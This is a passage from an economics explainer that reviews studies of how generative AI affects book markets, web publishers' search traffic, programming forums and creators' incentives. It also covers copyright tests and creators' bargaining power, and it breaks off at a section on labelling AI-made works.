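The estimate has changed between versions of the study. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel compared all books released from 2023 to 2025 with those from the three years before, without separating AI books from the rest. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), the decline in average quality alone would have cut consumer surplus by 13 per cent, but the larger number of books turned this into a gain of about 5 per cent. The 7 per cent figure for 2025 comes from the May version and should be dated accordingly. In the abstract of the latest version, Reimers and Waldfogel give no percentage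 and write that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly", which is the best current summary.

### What could make the estimate wrong

False alarms by the AI detector, Pangram, are probably a small problem. It flagged almost nothing in books from before ChatGPT, and the share it flagged later closely follows the growth in releases. Missed AI text is a bigger concern, because Pangram can miss AI-written chapters that follow a human-written opening. If successful AI books pass as human-written, the calculation understates what readers gain from AI.

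Ratings are an imperfect stand-in for sales. Using sales estimates for e-books from 2017 to 2022, Reimers and Waldfogel found a correlation of nearly 0.4 between ratings and sales a month after release, rising to 0.6 after about seven months. Those books came out before AI text was common, and readers of AI books may be more or less inclined to leave a rating. Amazon's sales ranks, which don't depend on ratings, also show AI books selling worse than the others.

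The adjustment for time on sale requires a lot of guesswork. The researchers projected every book's ratings to six years after release, but the newest books in the sample had been out for only about four months. They scaled up the ratings of these newer books using the growth in ratings of older books. An AI-written travel guide or software manual may not keep selling for six years.

Usage also shows only that someone chose a book, not whether they gained from it. Buyers who don't know that AI wrote a book may regret the purchase, and the lower star ratings of AI books suggest that their buyers have regrets more often.

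I think the most serious omission is the effort of searching. A logit model assumes that readers know every book on sale and find the best one effortlessly, so an additional book can never make them worse off. In the example with 100 human and 200 AI books, readers would lose overall if sorting through the larger catalogue used up just 5 per cent of their original surplus. Reimers and Waldfogel point out that star ratings help readers avoid bad books. But they also found that faster growth in releases did not detectably improve the best 200 new books in a category each month, only those further down, so someone who reads only the most popular new books may have gained nothing.

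The results may not hold outside Amazon's e-book shop either. New ISBNs, the identifying codes that most traditional publishers use, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. The increase in new books may have shown up later in other records, since Krass reports that self-published releases in the United States rose from 2.5 million in 2024 to more than 3.5 million in 2025.

### Readers compare AI with expert writers

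Most AI books of 2023 to 2025 were unpopular, but this may be due more to how people made them than to the limits of AI. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested AI writing under much better conditions. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen in the passage.

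ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the same instructions for all 50 authors. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a version of ChatGPT by training it further on the author's complete works, except the passage it would have to imitate. The 28 writers and 516 other college-educated readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing which was AI-made. They chose the better-written passage or, with the author's original in front of them, the one closer to its style.

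Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results for prompted models as odds ratios, converted here into the share of comparisons that the AI passage won.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI won | Fine-tuned AI won |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| Expert writers, closeness to style | 29% | 74% |
| Other readers, closeness to style | 51% | 80% |

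The experts clearly disliked the prompted AI passages, which they could probably recognise by their clichés, but general readers already thought them slightly better written than the human ones. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned AI passages to the human ones. The general readers agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance, so their preference is an average over very different tastes. Fine-tuned AI won most of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, so the preference for it was not due to a few of them.

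The human side of the comparison was weaker than it may appear, because the writers were imitating somebody else, not writing their own work, and no AI passage was compared with the real author's writing. The fine-tuned models also produced only one passage per author, so thousands of judgements depend on 30 AI-made texts.

Fine-tuning also made the AI passages hard to detect. Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Reimers and Waldfogel used the same detector, so they would have counted most books produced this way as human-written.

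Chakrabarty and colleagues calculate that fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words, the length of a novel, cost a median of $81. The same number of words would cost about $25,000 at the rates of the writers in the study. The $81 excludes the human work of planning, selecting and editing needed to produce a finished novel.

That work matters a great deal, since a novel of this length would need more than 220 passages of the size tested. Readers can tell from a short passage whether the sentences are good and the voice is convincing, but not whether the plot holds together, the characters stay consistent, or they would still want to continue after 200 pages. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that the 2024 models they tested could not write a coherent novel on their own, though they expected later ones to. Newer models are considerably better.

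Sales offer some evidence of how much readers value whole books written with AI. The most successful AI-heavy novel in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* sold about 80,000 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's share. Such successes are rare. Krass also describes an author who used chatbots to publish 200 romance novels in a year. Together they reportedly sold some 50,000 copies, an average of about 250 each.

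## What happens when an AI answer replaces a visit to the source?

A chatbot that uses retrieval relies on the pages it fetches for each answer, even though the answer may keep a reader from visiting them. An AI-written novel also competes with other novels, but its publisher doesn't need them to make each sale.

### The bargain behind the open web

Most websites let people read for free. They earn money from visitors who see advertisements, later subscribe or, in Wikipedia's case, donate. Many of those visitors arrive through search engines. For about two decades, publishers let search engines copy and index their pages at no charge and got readers in return.

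This bargain rested on custom, without a contract. The publisher Penske Media sued Google over its AI summaries in 2025, and a US court dismissed the suit in 2026 because the two companies had struck no formal bargain, according to a press report cited in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026). Penske has appealed.

Google uses a generative model to write summaries called AI Overviews, which it places above the ordinary search results with links to some of the pages it drew on. It introduced them for all US users in May 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that they appeared on 18 per cent of the searches the Pew Research Center observed in March 2025. According to an estimate that Liu cites, they appeared on 43 per cent of US searches by mid-2026.

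A lost visit costs the publisher money but doesn't necessarily cost Google any. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that at least half of the pages cited in the overviews carry display advertising, while Google's own search ads still appear alongside the overviews.

### How many visits the overviews take

Pew tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches with an AI summary and 15 per cent of searches without one. Hardly anyone clicked on the sources inside the summary.

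This comparison can't show that the summaries caused the difference. Google may show them mostly for questions with short answers, and those questions would lead to few clicks anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same 15 per cent for pages without summaries, warns against interpreting its data causally for this reason.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem by removing overviews for a randomly chosen group of users. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one group, the extension only recorded what they did. For another, it deleted every overview before they could see it and moved the other results up to fill the gap.

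When Google produced an overview, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overview had been removed. The overview cut clicks by 38 per cent. On searches without an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the overviews caused the difference. Since Google produced overviews for about 42 per cent of searches, websites lost roughly ten visits per 100 searches overall.

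In a later article on revised results, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8 per cent and report that links inside the overviews supplied only about 8 per cent of all clicks. Liu cites a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, that also found a fall of about 40 per cent.

Readers did not seem to benefit. At the end of the two weeks, both groups were equally satisfied with their searches and found information equally easily. But a general question about satisfaction could miss a few seconds saved on each search, and the results may differ on phones. If the gain to readers is close to zero, the overviews mostly move value from publishers to Google, and the main effect on readers will depend on whether publishers keep producing the pages.

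### Google's reply

Google maintains that its AI overviews complement websites because they make searching easier, so people search more, and the links lead them to useful pages. It has also argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality, meaning that these visitors are more interested in what they find.

Agarwal and Sen tested much of this. People who saw overviews made no more searches than people who didn't. If overviews removed only the visitors who wanted one quick fact, the remaining visits should have been longer on average, but the researchers found no difference in the time people spent on a site or in how often they left immediately. Their two-week test may have been too short to detect slow growth in searching, so it is weaker evidence on that point than on the quality of clicks.

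Some figures are more favourable to Google. AdExchanger cites an analysis by Semrush, a marketing-data company, of search terms that bring up overviews. The share of these searches that ended without a click fell from over 45 per cent in January 2025 to 38 per cent in October. But Google was extending overviews to many more kinds of search over the same period, and the share may have fallen simply because the added searches were ones that lead to more clicks.

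The effect also depends on the site. Reddit, a discussion site, seems to have gained. Zhang and colleagues found more comments and more commenters in Reddit communities exposed to AI Overviews. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) suggests that Reddit had little to lose because it seldom ranks near the top of ordinary search results, and could gain some visibility because overviews cite it often.

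### Wikipedia's missing readers

Wikipedia is in the opposite position because it usually ranks near the top of search results and its short factual articles are easy to summarise. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and about 530,000 with their French versions, from December 2023 to December 2024. American readers got AI Overviews during that period, but readers in Germany and France did not by default. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.5 per cent relative to the German ones and 4.8 per cent relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month.

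This is much less than the 38 per cent in the experiment, partly because it averages over many readers who never saw an overview. Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss came from American readers, it would be 12 to 14 per cent of their visits from search engines, and they saw overviews on only some searches. Google disputes how the study measures visits from search, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). The comparison would also be misleading if something else had reduced English readers' use of Wikipedia that year.

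In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that human page views were about 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains that the foundation had first seen a surge in visitors, which turned out to be bots disguised as people. The decline became visible only after the foundation reclassified that traffic. The foundation blames both AI and social media, but comparing two years of page views is not enough to measure the effect of each.

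Wikipedia has no ad revenue to lose, but its editors and donors start out as readers. The Wikimedia Foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer of both, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

### Chatbots send even fewer readers

In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) analysed browsing records from American households between October 2024 and July 2025. People moved on to another website in 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 per cent of Google queries. About three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months.

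Many people use ChatGPT for things no website would have done for them, such as drafting a letter, so the gap exaggerates the loss to websites. Whether people search less once they have a chatbot matters more. Shi and colleagues found that households' searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly when they took up ChatGPT, then fell by about 39 per cent of their earlier average after 20 to 30 weeks.

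Households choose when to start using ChatGPT, so any change in their searching at that point could have another cause. Shi and colleagues therefore also looked at 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to users without an account. Conventional searches did not change detectably overall, but they fell by 36 per cent among households that had searched relatively little before. This is good evidence that chatbots replace searches for some users, but the effect on the average user remains uncertain.

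Those records end in mid-2025, and more visits are at stake now. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

### What happened to publishers that blocked AI

A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask certain crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, to stay away. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studied 30 large newspaper sites between the launches of ChatGPT in November 2022 and AI Overviews in May 2024. About three quarters blocked AI crawlers this way at some point, mostly from mid-2023 onward.

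The sites blocked the bots at different times, so Zhao and Berman could compare sites that had just blocked them with sites that did so later or never. Visits to the blocking sites fell by about 7 per cent within six weeks. Some of the lost visits could have been the bots' own, but data from a panel of human readers show a fall of similar size. That panel is small, however, and its estimate is also compatible with no fall. After about 20 weeks the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and news sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic showed no sign of it.

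Zhao and Berman suspect that chatbots mentioned the blocking publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This is unlikely for crawlers that only gather training data, because visits fell quickly and months can pass before a new model uses what those crawlers collect. A later study by Lin, cited by Liu, found that news sites lost ground in traffic rankings when they blocked the crawler OpenAI uses for search, but not when they blocked the one it uses for training. This makes sense because a site that refuses retrieval is left out of answers that might have led to a visit, whereas refusing training loses it few readers.

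Besides blocking, publishers responded by adding interactive features to their pages much faster than retailers did. Zhao and Berman found no sign that publishers cut editorial hiring more than other hiring.

### When a forum empties

Programmers answer each other's questions for free on Stack Overflow, and chatbots trained on its archive now answer the same questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared posting there with posting on Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to these forums. Burtch and colleagues also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but none in Reddit's programming communities, possibly because people go there for company as well as answers.

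These studies cover the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. AI has become far better at programming since then, so it probably draws more users away from such forums now. Reddit's 2026 results, though, suggest that sites built around conversation can still grow.

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024) prove in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* that users can all end up worse off by switching from a forum to a chatbot, even if the chatbot gives better answers. They name the result after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who discovered that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey longer, because each driver takes the route that is fastest for them and together they clog it.

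In Taitler and Ben-Porat's model, users choose repeatedly between an AI service and a forum. The forum has a network effect, which means that it becomes more useful as more people take part. Users choose as in the logit model for e-books, so most of them, but not all, pick the better option. If the AI is worth A to a user and the forum is worth F, the share of users who choose the AI is

exp(βA) / (exp(βA) + exp(βF)),

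where β (beta) measures how strongly users react to a difference in value.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the forum is worth 10 a year to each user if everybody took part the previous year, and proportionally less if fewer did. A chatbot trained on its archive is worth 12 in its first year and 2 less each year after that, because people ask about new software that the archive doesn't cover. β is 1.

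| Year | Value of the AI | Value of the forum | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 88% |
| 2 | 10 | 1.2 | over 99% |
| 3 | 8 | almost 0 | over 99% |
| 4 | 6 | almost 0 | over 99% |
| 5 | 4 | almost 0 | 98% |

The AI is the better choice for each user in every year. But someone who always picks it gets a total of 40 over the five years, while the forum alone would have given them 50. No user can fix this alone, because anyone who goes back to the forum in year 5 finds it empty.

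The company could retrain the chatbot on newer questions, but retraining costs money and the forum now produces few of them. The company also has little competitive reason to retrain, because the value of the forum it has to beat has fallen from 10 in year 1 to zero by year 3.

The theorem proves only that such an outcome is possible. If the chatbot in the example lost only 1 a year, users would get exactly 50 and lose nothing. The forum in the model is also passive, whereas a real one could block crawlers, sell its archive or add features a chatbot lacks. And AI companies have other sources, such as software manuals and their own users' conversations.

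### A right to leave that almost nobody used

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tried to give websites more control over how Google used their content. Google had long let sites opt out of having their content used to train its Gemini models, but until 2026 they could not opt out of AI Overviews without hurting their position in search.

| What a website can do | Does it keep the site out of AI Overviews? | Cost in ordinary Google search |
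|---|---|---|
| Block Google's search crawler | Yes | Pages disappear or lose their description |
| Forbid text snippets | Yes | Listings lose their description, which costs clicks |
| Block Google-Extended, the control for AI training | No | None |
| Use the new setting of 2026 | Yes | None, according to Google |

Economists call the old arrangement a tie. A company supplies something its partners cannot do without, here a place in Google's results, only if they accept a second deal they might otherwise refuse. A tie can also weaken rivals, because an AI company that cannot offer search traffic in exchange may have to pay for content that Google gets free.

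On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from its generative AI features without a penalty in search. The order also requires Google to attribute sources more clearly (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*). Google opened the opt-out setting to websites worldwide on 31 August.

Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu checked whether sites used it by looking for those that kept their rank in ordinary results but vanished from the overviews. A week after the launch, more than 99.5 per cent of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers were still being cited. By mid-November the share of sites without citations had not risen. Even Penske Media, which had sued Google for using its content, was cited as often as before.

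The experiment may explain why. When an overview appears, the ordinary results together get about 38 clicks per 100 searches. If one site withdraws, Google can write the overview from other pages, so the total stays at 38 and the site loses any clicks on its citation. The total would rise to 61 only if so many sites withdrew that Google could no longer write the overview. Much like the forum's users, each publisher has a reason to stay even if all would be better off leaving.

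A publisher with the right to opt out can still negotiate a higher price if its threat to do so is credible. MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026) reports that the CMA suggests its order strengthens publishers' negotiating position. This is plausible for a newspaper with exclusive reporting, or for many publishers acting together, but not for one of fifty sites with the same recipe. Google already pays about a hundred invited publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer, according to trade press reports cited by Liu. The competition lawyer Tim Cowen, quoted in Stronach's *Study*, objects that the CMA's rules provide no mechanism for payment.

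Eleven weeks is also a short time, and the current setting applies to a whole domain, subdomain or directory. The CMA requires control over individual pages by March 2027. A newspaper might then withhold its investigations from the overviews but leave its weather page in. Publishers may also fear that leaving the overviews will eventually hurt their ranking, but a separate CMA rule requires Google to rank ordinary results objectively (Saran, 2026, *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*).

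### Cases that could lead to payment

The European Commission has been investigating since December 2025 whether Google used publishers' content for AI Overviews without letting them refuse. Google's new setting addresses part of that complaint, so the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about it, with replies due by 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). Five French publisher groups filed their own complaint in October, after Google launched the overviews in France in July. Fines can reach 10 per cent of Google's global annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The risk of a fine gives Google reason to offer better terms even to publishers that would not dare to leave.

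*French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a French press association urged the national competition authority in August 2026 to make Google pay for the content in its overviews. This goes further than a right to refuse. Such an order would help even publishers that Google could easily replace, because they would not have to threaten to withdraw their content. It would also require someone to decide how much a page is worth when it is used in an AI answer.

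### Charging the crawlers

Technical controls let websites bargain without a regulator. The oldest, robots.txt, is only a request that crawlers can ignore. Studies cited by Liu found that reputable news outlets block AI crawlers several times as often as sites that spread misinformation, so a crawler that obeys robots.txt collects a worse selection of news for AI systems to learn from.

Pay-per-crawl lets a website charge AI companies for access instead of simply blocking their crawlers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing it in July 2025. The site sets a price, and Cloudflare delivers the page to an AI company's crawler only if the company agrees to pay. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard completed in December 2025, lets a site state terms that crawlers can read, such as a fee for each visit or for each answer that uses the page. With RSL, small sites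 don't have to negotiate separately with every AI company, but the standard can't stop a crawler without a system like Cloudflare's to enforce it.

Neither tool requires an AI company to buy, so a site whose information is available elsewhere may earn nothing. The tools also work poorly against Google, which uses a single index for its search results and its overviews. A site that blocked Google's search crawler until Google paid would drop out of its search results, and the new setting lets a site withhold its content but not charge for it. For now, crawler fees fall mainly on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which could give Google an even larger cost advantage in AI search.

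## Will people keep creating, and does AI need them to?

In Taitler and Ben-Porat's model of a forum and a chatbot, human contributions can stop permanently. Li (2024), in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, more hopefully argues from an equally simple model that AI can never replace all human creators. In Li's model, AI output gets worse as creators leave, which gives people a reason to start creating again.

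### A model in which some people always create

The argument comes from finance. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that share prices cannot reflect all available information if it is costly to gather, because nobody would pay to gather information that prices already reflected. Li replaces the investors who do research with creators, and the investors who rely on market prices with AI users.

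Everyone in the model wants some content, such as a text or a picture. Each person can create it at a cost of C, for a benefit of R, or have AI generate it at a lower cost, c. The share of people who create is λ (lambda). The benefit of AI content, r(λ), rises from zero when nobody creates to almost R when everybody does, because AI has more and fresher human work to learn from when more people create.

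Suppose R is 10, C is 4 and c is 1, so a creator gains 6. If nobody created, AI users would be paying 1 for something worthless, and any of them could do better by creating. If everybody created, a person who switched to AI would gain almost 9 instead of 6. Neither situation can last. People stop switching only when both choices are equally good:

R − C = r(λ) − c.

With these numbers, r(λ) has to be 7. If AI content is worth 10λ, this happens when 70 per cent of people create. If more people create, AI is the better choice and some creators switch to it. If fewer do, some AI users go back to creating.

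The proof rules out a world with no creators, but the share of people who create could still be very small. If AI content were already worth 7 when one person in a hundred created, the share would settle at 1 per cent. Li accepts that better AI means fewer creators. The equation implies that the share rises when AI becomes more expensive to run, although the paper states that it falls. If c rises from 1 to 2 in the example, the share rises from 70 to 80 per cent.

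The equation also implies, though Li does not discuss this, that everyone ends up with a gain of 6, the same as they would have had without AI, because people keep switching to AI until the loss of fresh human work cancels out the savings. If 85 per cent created instead of 70, the average gain would be slightly higher, at about 6.2. But creators receive nothing for what their work adds to AI, so the extra 15 per cent have no reason to create rather than use AI.

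People in this model create only for themselves, so they never have to find a buyer. For the illustrator in the earlier example, human work would still not pay even if AI pictures lost half their value. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, do have human and AI creators compete, and also find that the two can coexist stably. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* models people who contribute to a public good. It finds that training AI on their contributions gives them more reason to make contributions that take more effort, which raises overall quality. This seems to fit Wikipedia editors better than people who have to sell their work.

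### Can AI do without new human work?

Li's result depends on the assumption that AI content is worth nothing when nobody creates. If it were worth 8 in the example, AI users would gain 7 even with no creators left, compared with 6 from creating, and everyone would switch to AI permanently. The result holds only if AI content without new human work is worth less than 7, or, in general, less than R − C + c.

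For many kinds of work, AI clearly needs at least some new human work to learn from. A model trained on everything published up to 2026 could still write a passable romance novel in 2030, but it would have no information about the events, slang and fashions of the years between. Its news reports would be useless as soon as its training data ended, though its landscape pictures might be hardly any worse.

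Developers can also train models on synthetic data, meaning text or images generated by other models. The best-known warning against this is *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

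When AI models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one picture in a thousand is in an unusual style, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly generates a thousand pictures to train the next model. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is in that style, which would leave the next model with no examples from which to learn it.

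However, the damage was much smaller when Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original human text in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that errors stopped building up if developers added synthetic data to the human data instead of replacing the human data with it. Developers have no reason to throw away their archives of human text, and models have kept improving while AI text spread across the web. Model collapse is therefore a poor reason to expect that AI companies will soon depend on today's creators.

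Synthetic data is most useful in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times, and the developer can train it on the attempts that succeed. No program can check in the same way whether a joke is funny or a song is moving, so developers need human judgement. Much of it comes from users, who choose between two answers or ask for a rewrite, so a company can learn a lot about which AI outputs people like without paying professional writers.

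News is harder to replace, since somebody has to find out what happened. Li concedes that the result may not hold if AI learns directly from the physical world. Sensors and cameras could supply weather reports and match results fairly soon, but interviewing a reluctant witness would be much harder.

Existing human text is also running short. In one Epoch AI scenario reported by Silicon Canals, developers use up the whole stock by 2027 because they train models on about five times as much text as would make training most efficient. New writing appears far more slowly than training datasets have grown. This scarcity, which is central to Yang and Zhang's model of copyright policy, could make each new work more valuable to AI companies, but it also pushes developers towards synthetic data.

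### Who cuts back when AI arrives?

Some creators cut back simply because a company used their work for training. Peukert and colleagues (2024) studied Unsplash, a site where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash released a set of 25,000 pictures that companies could use to train AI. Photographers with pictures in the set left the site at a higher rate than other photographers and uploaded far fewer new pictures. Professionals and the more successful photographers reacted most strongly.

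Good image generators did not exist yet, and photographers outside the set would later face the same AI competition, so the difference looks like a response by photographers in the set to the use of their pictures. Kim and colleagues report that uploads fell by between 21 and 38 per cent in this study and a similar one by Lin, on digital artists. Both studies looked mainly at productive or popular creators.

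Kim and colleagues measured the effect of competition on a much broader group, using data on about 735,000 established creators on Pixiv. NovelAI's image generator launched in October 2022, and anyone could use it for as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-made, but only 4 per cent of new comics were, so the researchers could compare illustrators with comic artists.

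| Illustrators, relative to comic artists | Change after the launch |
|---|---|
| All illustrators, monthly uploads | −10% |
| Those who mostly posted links to paid work | −14% |
| The most productive 1% | about −15% |
| The less productive half | about +7% |
| New bookmarks per illustration | about −30% |

Bookmarks, which measure viewers' attention, fell about three times as much as uploads. Most illustrators evidently kept drawing for a smaller audience in the first six months after the launch, when the data end. That is too early to see whether they gave up later or whether fewer young people took up illustration. Comic artists also faced some AI competition, so the real decline may be larger. The increase among the less productive half is harder to explain, but Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped these illustrators with sketches and details.

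Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the established creators switched to posting mainly AI pictures. Newcomers made most of the AI pictures, and newcomer illustrators who used AI posted about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. A site can therefore fill up with pictures while supplying less new human work for AI to learn from. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) found a similar pattern in a sample of popular artists on DeviantArt, another art site, where total uploads rose while those of established artists fell. This evidence is weaker, because some established artists stop posting each year regardless of AI.

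None of these studies measured creators' total earnings. The Freelance League of Japan surveyed 24,991 creative workers, mostly visual artists, and 88.6 per cent considered AI a serious threat to their livelihood, according to Automaton's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat” to their livelihood*. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that only about 12 per cent had lost income to AI over the past year, including 2.7 per cent who had lost more than half. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer. But fear can reduce output before income falls, as it apparently did on the stock-image platform before AI pictures arrived.

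On Amazon, by contrast, earlier authors kept publishing. One likely reason is that AI books attracted relatively few readers, so they took less of these authors' audience. Many readers also choose a novel because they know the author, whereas someone browsing Pixiv for a picture of a Pokémon character can easily bookmark a different artist's version.

Differences in method may explain part of the contrast. The Amazon study followed the same authors over time and had no comparison group like the comic artists, so a general boom in self-publishing could have hidden some loss from AI. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because a 10 per cent fall in uploads means that most illustrators carried on.

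### When does a single creator matter?

AI companies may need creators in general without needing any particular one. Liang and Lu propose that an AI output should infringe a work's copyright if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. Courts currently ask whether the output is substantially similar to the original, which can lead to a different result. An imitation of a highly unusual novelist might copy no sentence and still infringe under the proposed test, because the model could not have learned that style from other books. A picture that closely resembles one photographer's sunset might not infringe under it, because the model could have learned to produce it from thousands of other sunset pictures.

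We can picture the test with pins on a board, where each pin is a song, placed further right the more cheerful it is and further up the more complex it is. Suppose a model can generate any blend of existing songs. A rubber band stretched around all the pins then encloses everything the model can generate, an area mathematicians call the convex hull. If we remove a pin at the edge, the band tightens, and the area it no longer covers contains the outputs that infringe on the missing song. Removing a pin in the middle doesn't change the area, so under this test no outputs infringe on that song.

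If there are only four songs, one at each corner of a square, removing any one leaves a triangle with half the square's area. Each songwriter can therefore claim half of what the model generates, and together their claims cover everything except the exact centre. Now suppose four more songwriters each release a song just inside a different corner, 5 per cent of the square's width from each of the two nearest edges. Removing a corner song now shrinks the area by only 5 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the square doesn't depend on any single song.

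The four new songs could even be AI-made imitations. Liang and Lu prove that when an infringing output joins the training data, the range of non-infringing outputs grows, because the model can now learn to produce similar work from the imitation instead of the original. Many imitations can therefore weaken the original artist's claim, even if each one infringed when it appeared. Liang and Lu conclude that if regulators adopted their test late, very few creators would still be able to show that a model depended on their work.

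Applying the test literally would mean retraining a model without the disputed work, which is usually far too expensive. Liang and Lu suggest approximating this with techniques that remove the work's influence from a finished model. A court could also compare models from different developers. If a model trained without the work produces the same kind of output, the work was probably not essential.

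### What changes as the archive grows

Liang and Lu's main theorem assumes that creative work is light-tailed, which means that extreme works are exponentially rare. Even the boldest new work then usually goes only a little further than the boldest one before it. If this is true in every direction, the share of possible outputs that depend on no single work approaches 100 per cent as more works enter the training data.

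In a heavy-tailed field, a new work occasionally goes far beyond everything before it, and the model can reach that level only with that work. Liang and Lu give an example, though not a general theorem, in which the model can still depend on a single work however large the archive becomes.

A simpler, one-dimensional case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose works differ only in how far they depart from convention, and a model can generate anything between pure convention and the boldest existing work. Every output bolder than the second-boldest work depends on the boldest one. The table shows the average share of possible outputs that fall in this range. The light-tailed column uses an exponential distribution, and the heavy-tailed column uses a Pareto distribution in which each doubling of the distance from convention cuts the number of works at least that far out to a quarter.

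| Works in the training data | Light-tailed field | Heavy-tailed field |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 33% |
| 1 million | 7% | 33% |

In the light-tailed case, the model's dependence on the boldest works disappears slowly, but almost nobody makes those works. In both columns, removing any work other than the boldest does not change what the model can generate.

Liang and Lu suggest that genre fiction and commercial films may be light-tailed, and avant-garde art and literary fiction heavy-tailed, but they don't measure this. Sales figures would not show whether they are right, because a conventional work can be a hit.

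Creators may also change the distribution themselves. Liang and Lu conjecture that they will aim for its edge, where AI still depends on them. Kim and colleagues found a small hint of this on Pixiv. Before the launch, the tags most popular with AI users made up about 20 per cent of the tags used by the illustrators most exposed to AI, and that share fell by about 2 percentage points afterwards. However, avoiding a crowded subject is much easier than inventing a new style.

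### Bargaining alone and together

A creator's bargaining power depends on what the AI company would lose if that creator refused to sell. In a large field where few creators' work is far more valuable than the rest, the company would lose close to nothing if almost any one of them refused, even if it could not have built its model without creators as a group. It can therefore approach them one at a time and offer each very little.

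*Market Design for AI* (2026) studies an AI company with enough buying power to set the price of human work. The company pays too little to encourage as much creative effort as would be best for society. When works are similar, a creator who sells one also sells part of what the AI could have learned from the others. In the paper's economic model, this similarity determines which creators bear the shortfall, but does not in itself make the overall shortfall worse.

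Some authors are in a stronger position because customers want them in particular. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a model imitated an author far more convincingly after further training on that author's complete works. A company that wants to sell such imitations therefore needs that author's books and can't substitute another writer's, although it may not need permission to use them if a court allows the training.

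Other creators can gain from bargaining together. On the board with eight songs, removing a corner song shrinks the model's range by 5 per cent, and removing only the song next to it has no effect, but removing both cuts the range in half. The two songwriters can therefore demand far more as a pair than separately, and Liang and Lu expect that group licences could sell for more than individual ones combined.

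A pair would soon lose this advantage if other songwriters kept writing in the same niche. Liang and Lu conjecture that any group of limited size becomes negligible as the archive grows. To keep its bargaining power, a group would have to grow along with the archive, as a collecting society might if it signed up most new songwriters. How fast it would need to grow is an open question.

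## Do labels on AI-made works help buyers and human creators?

A novelist with no bargaining power over AI companies can still earn a living from readers who prefer books by people. But those readers need to know which books people wrote. An output label, a public notice that a work is AI-made, could give them that information.

### How hidden AI use drives out human work

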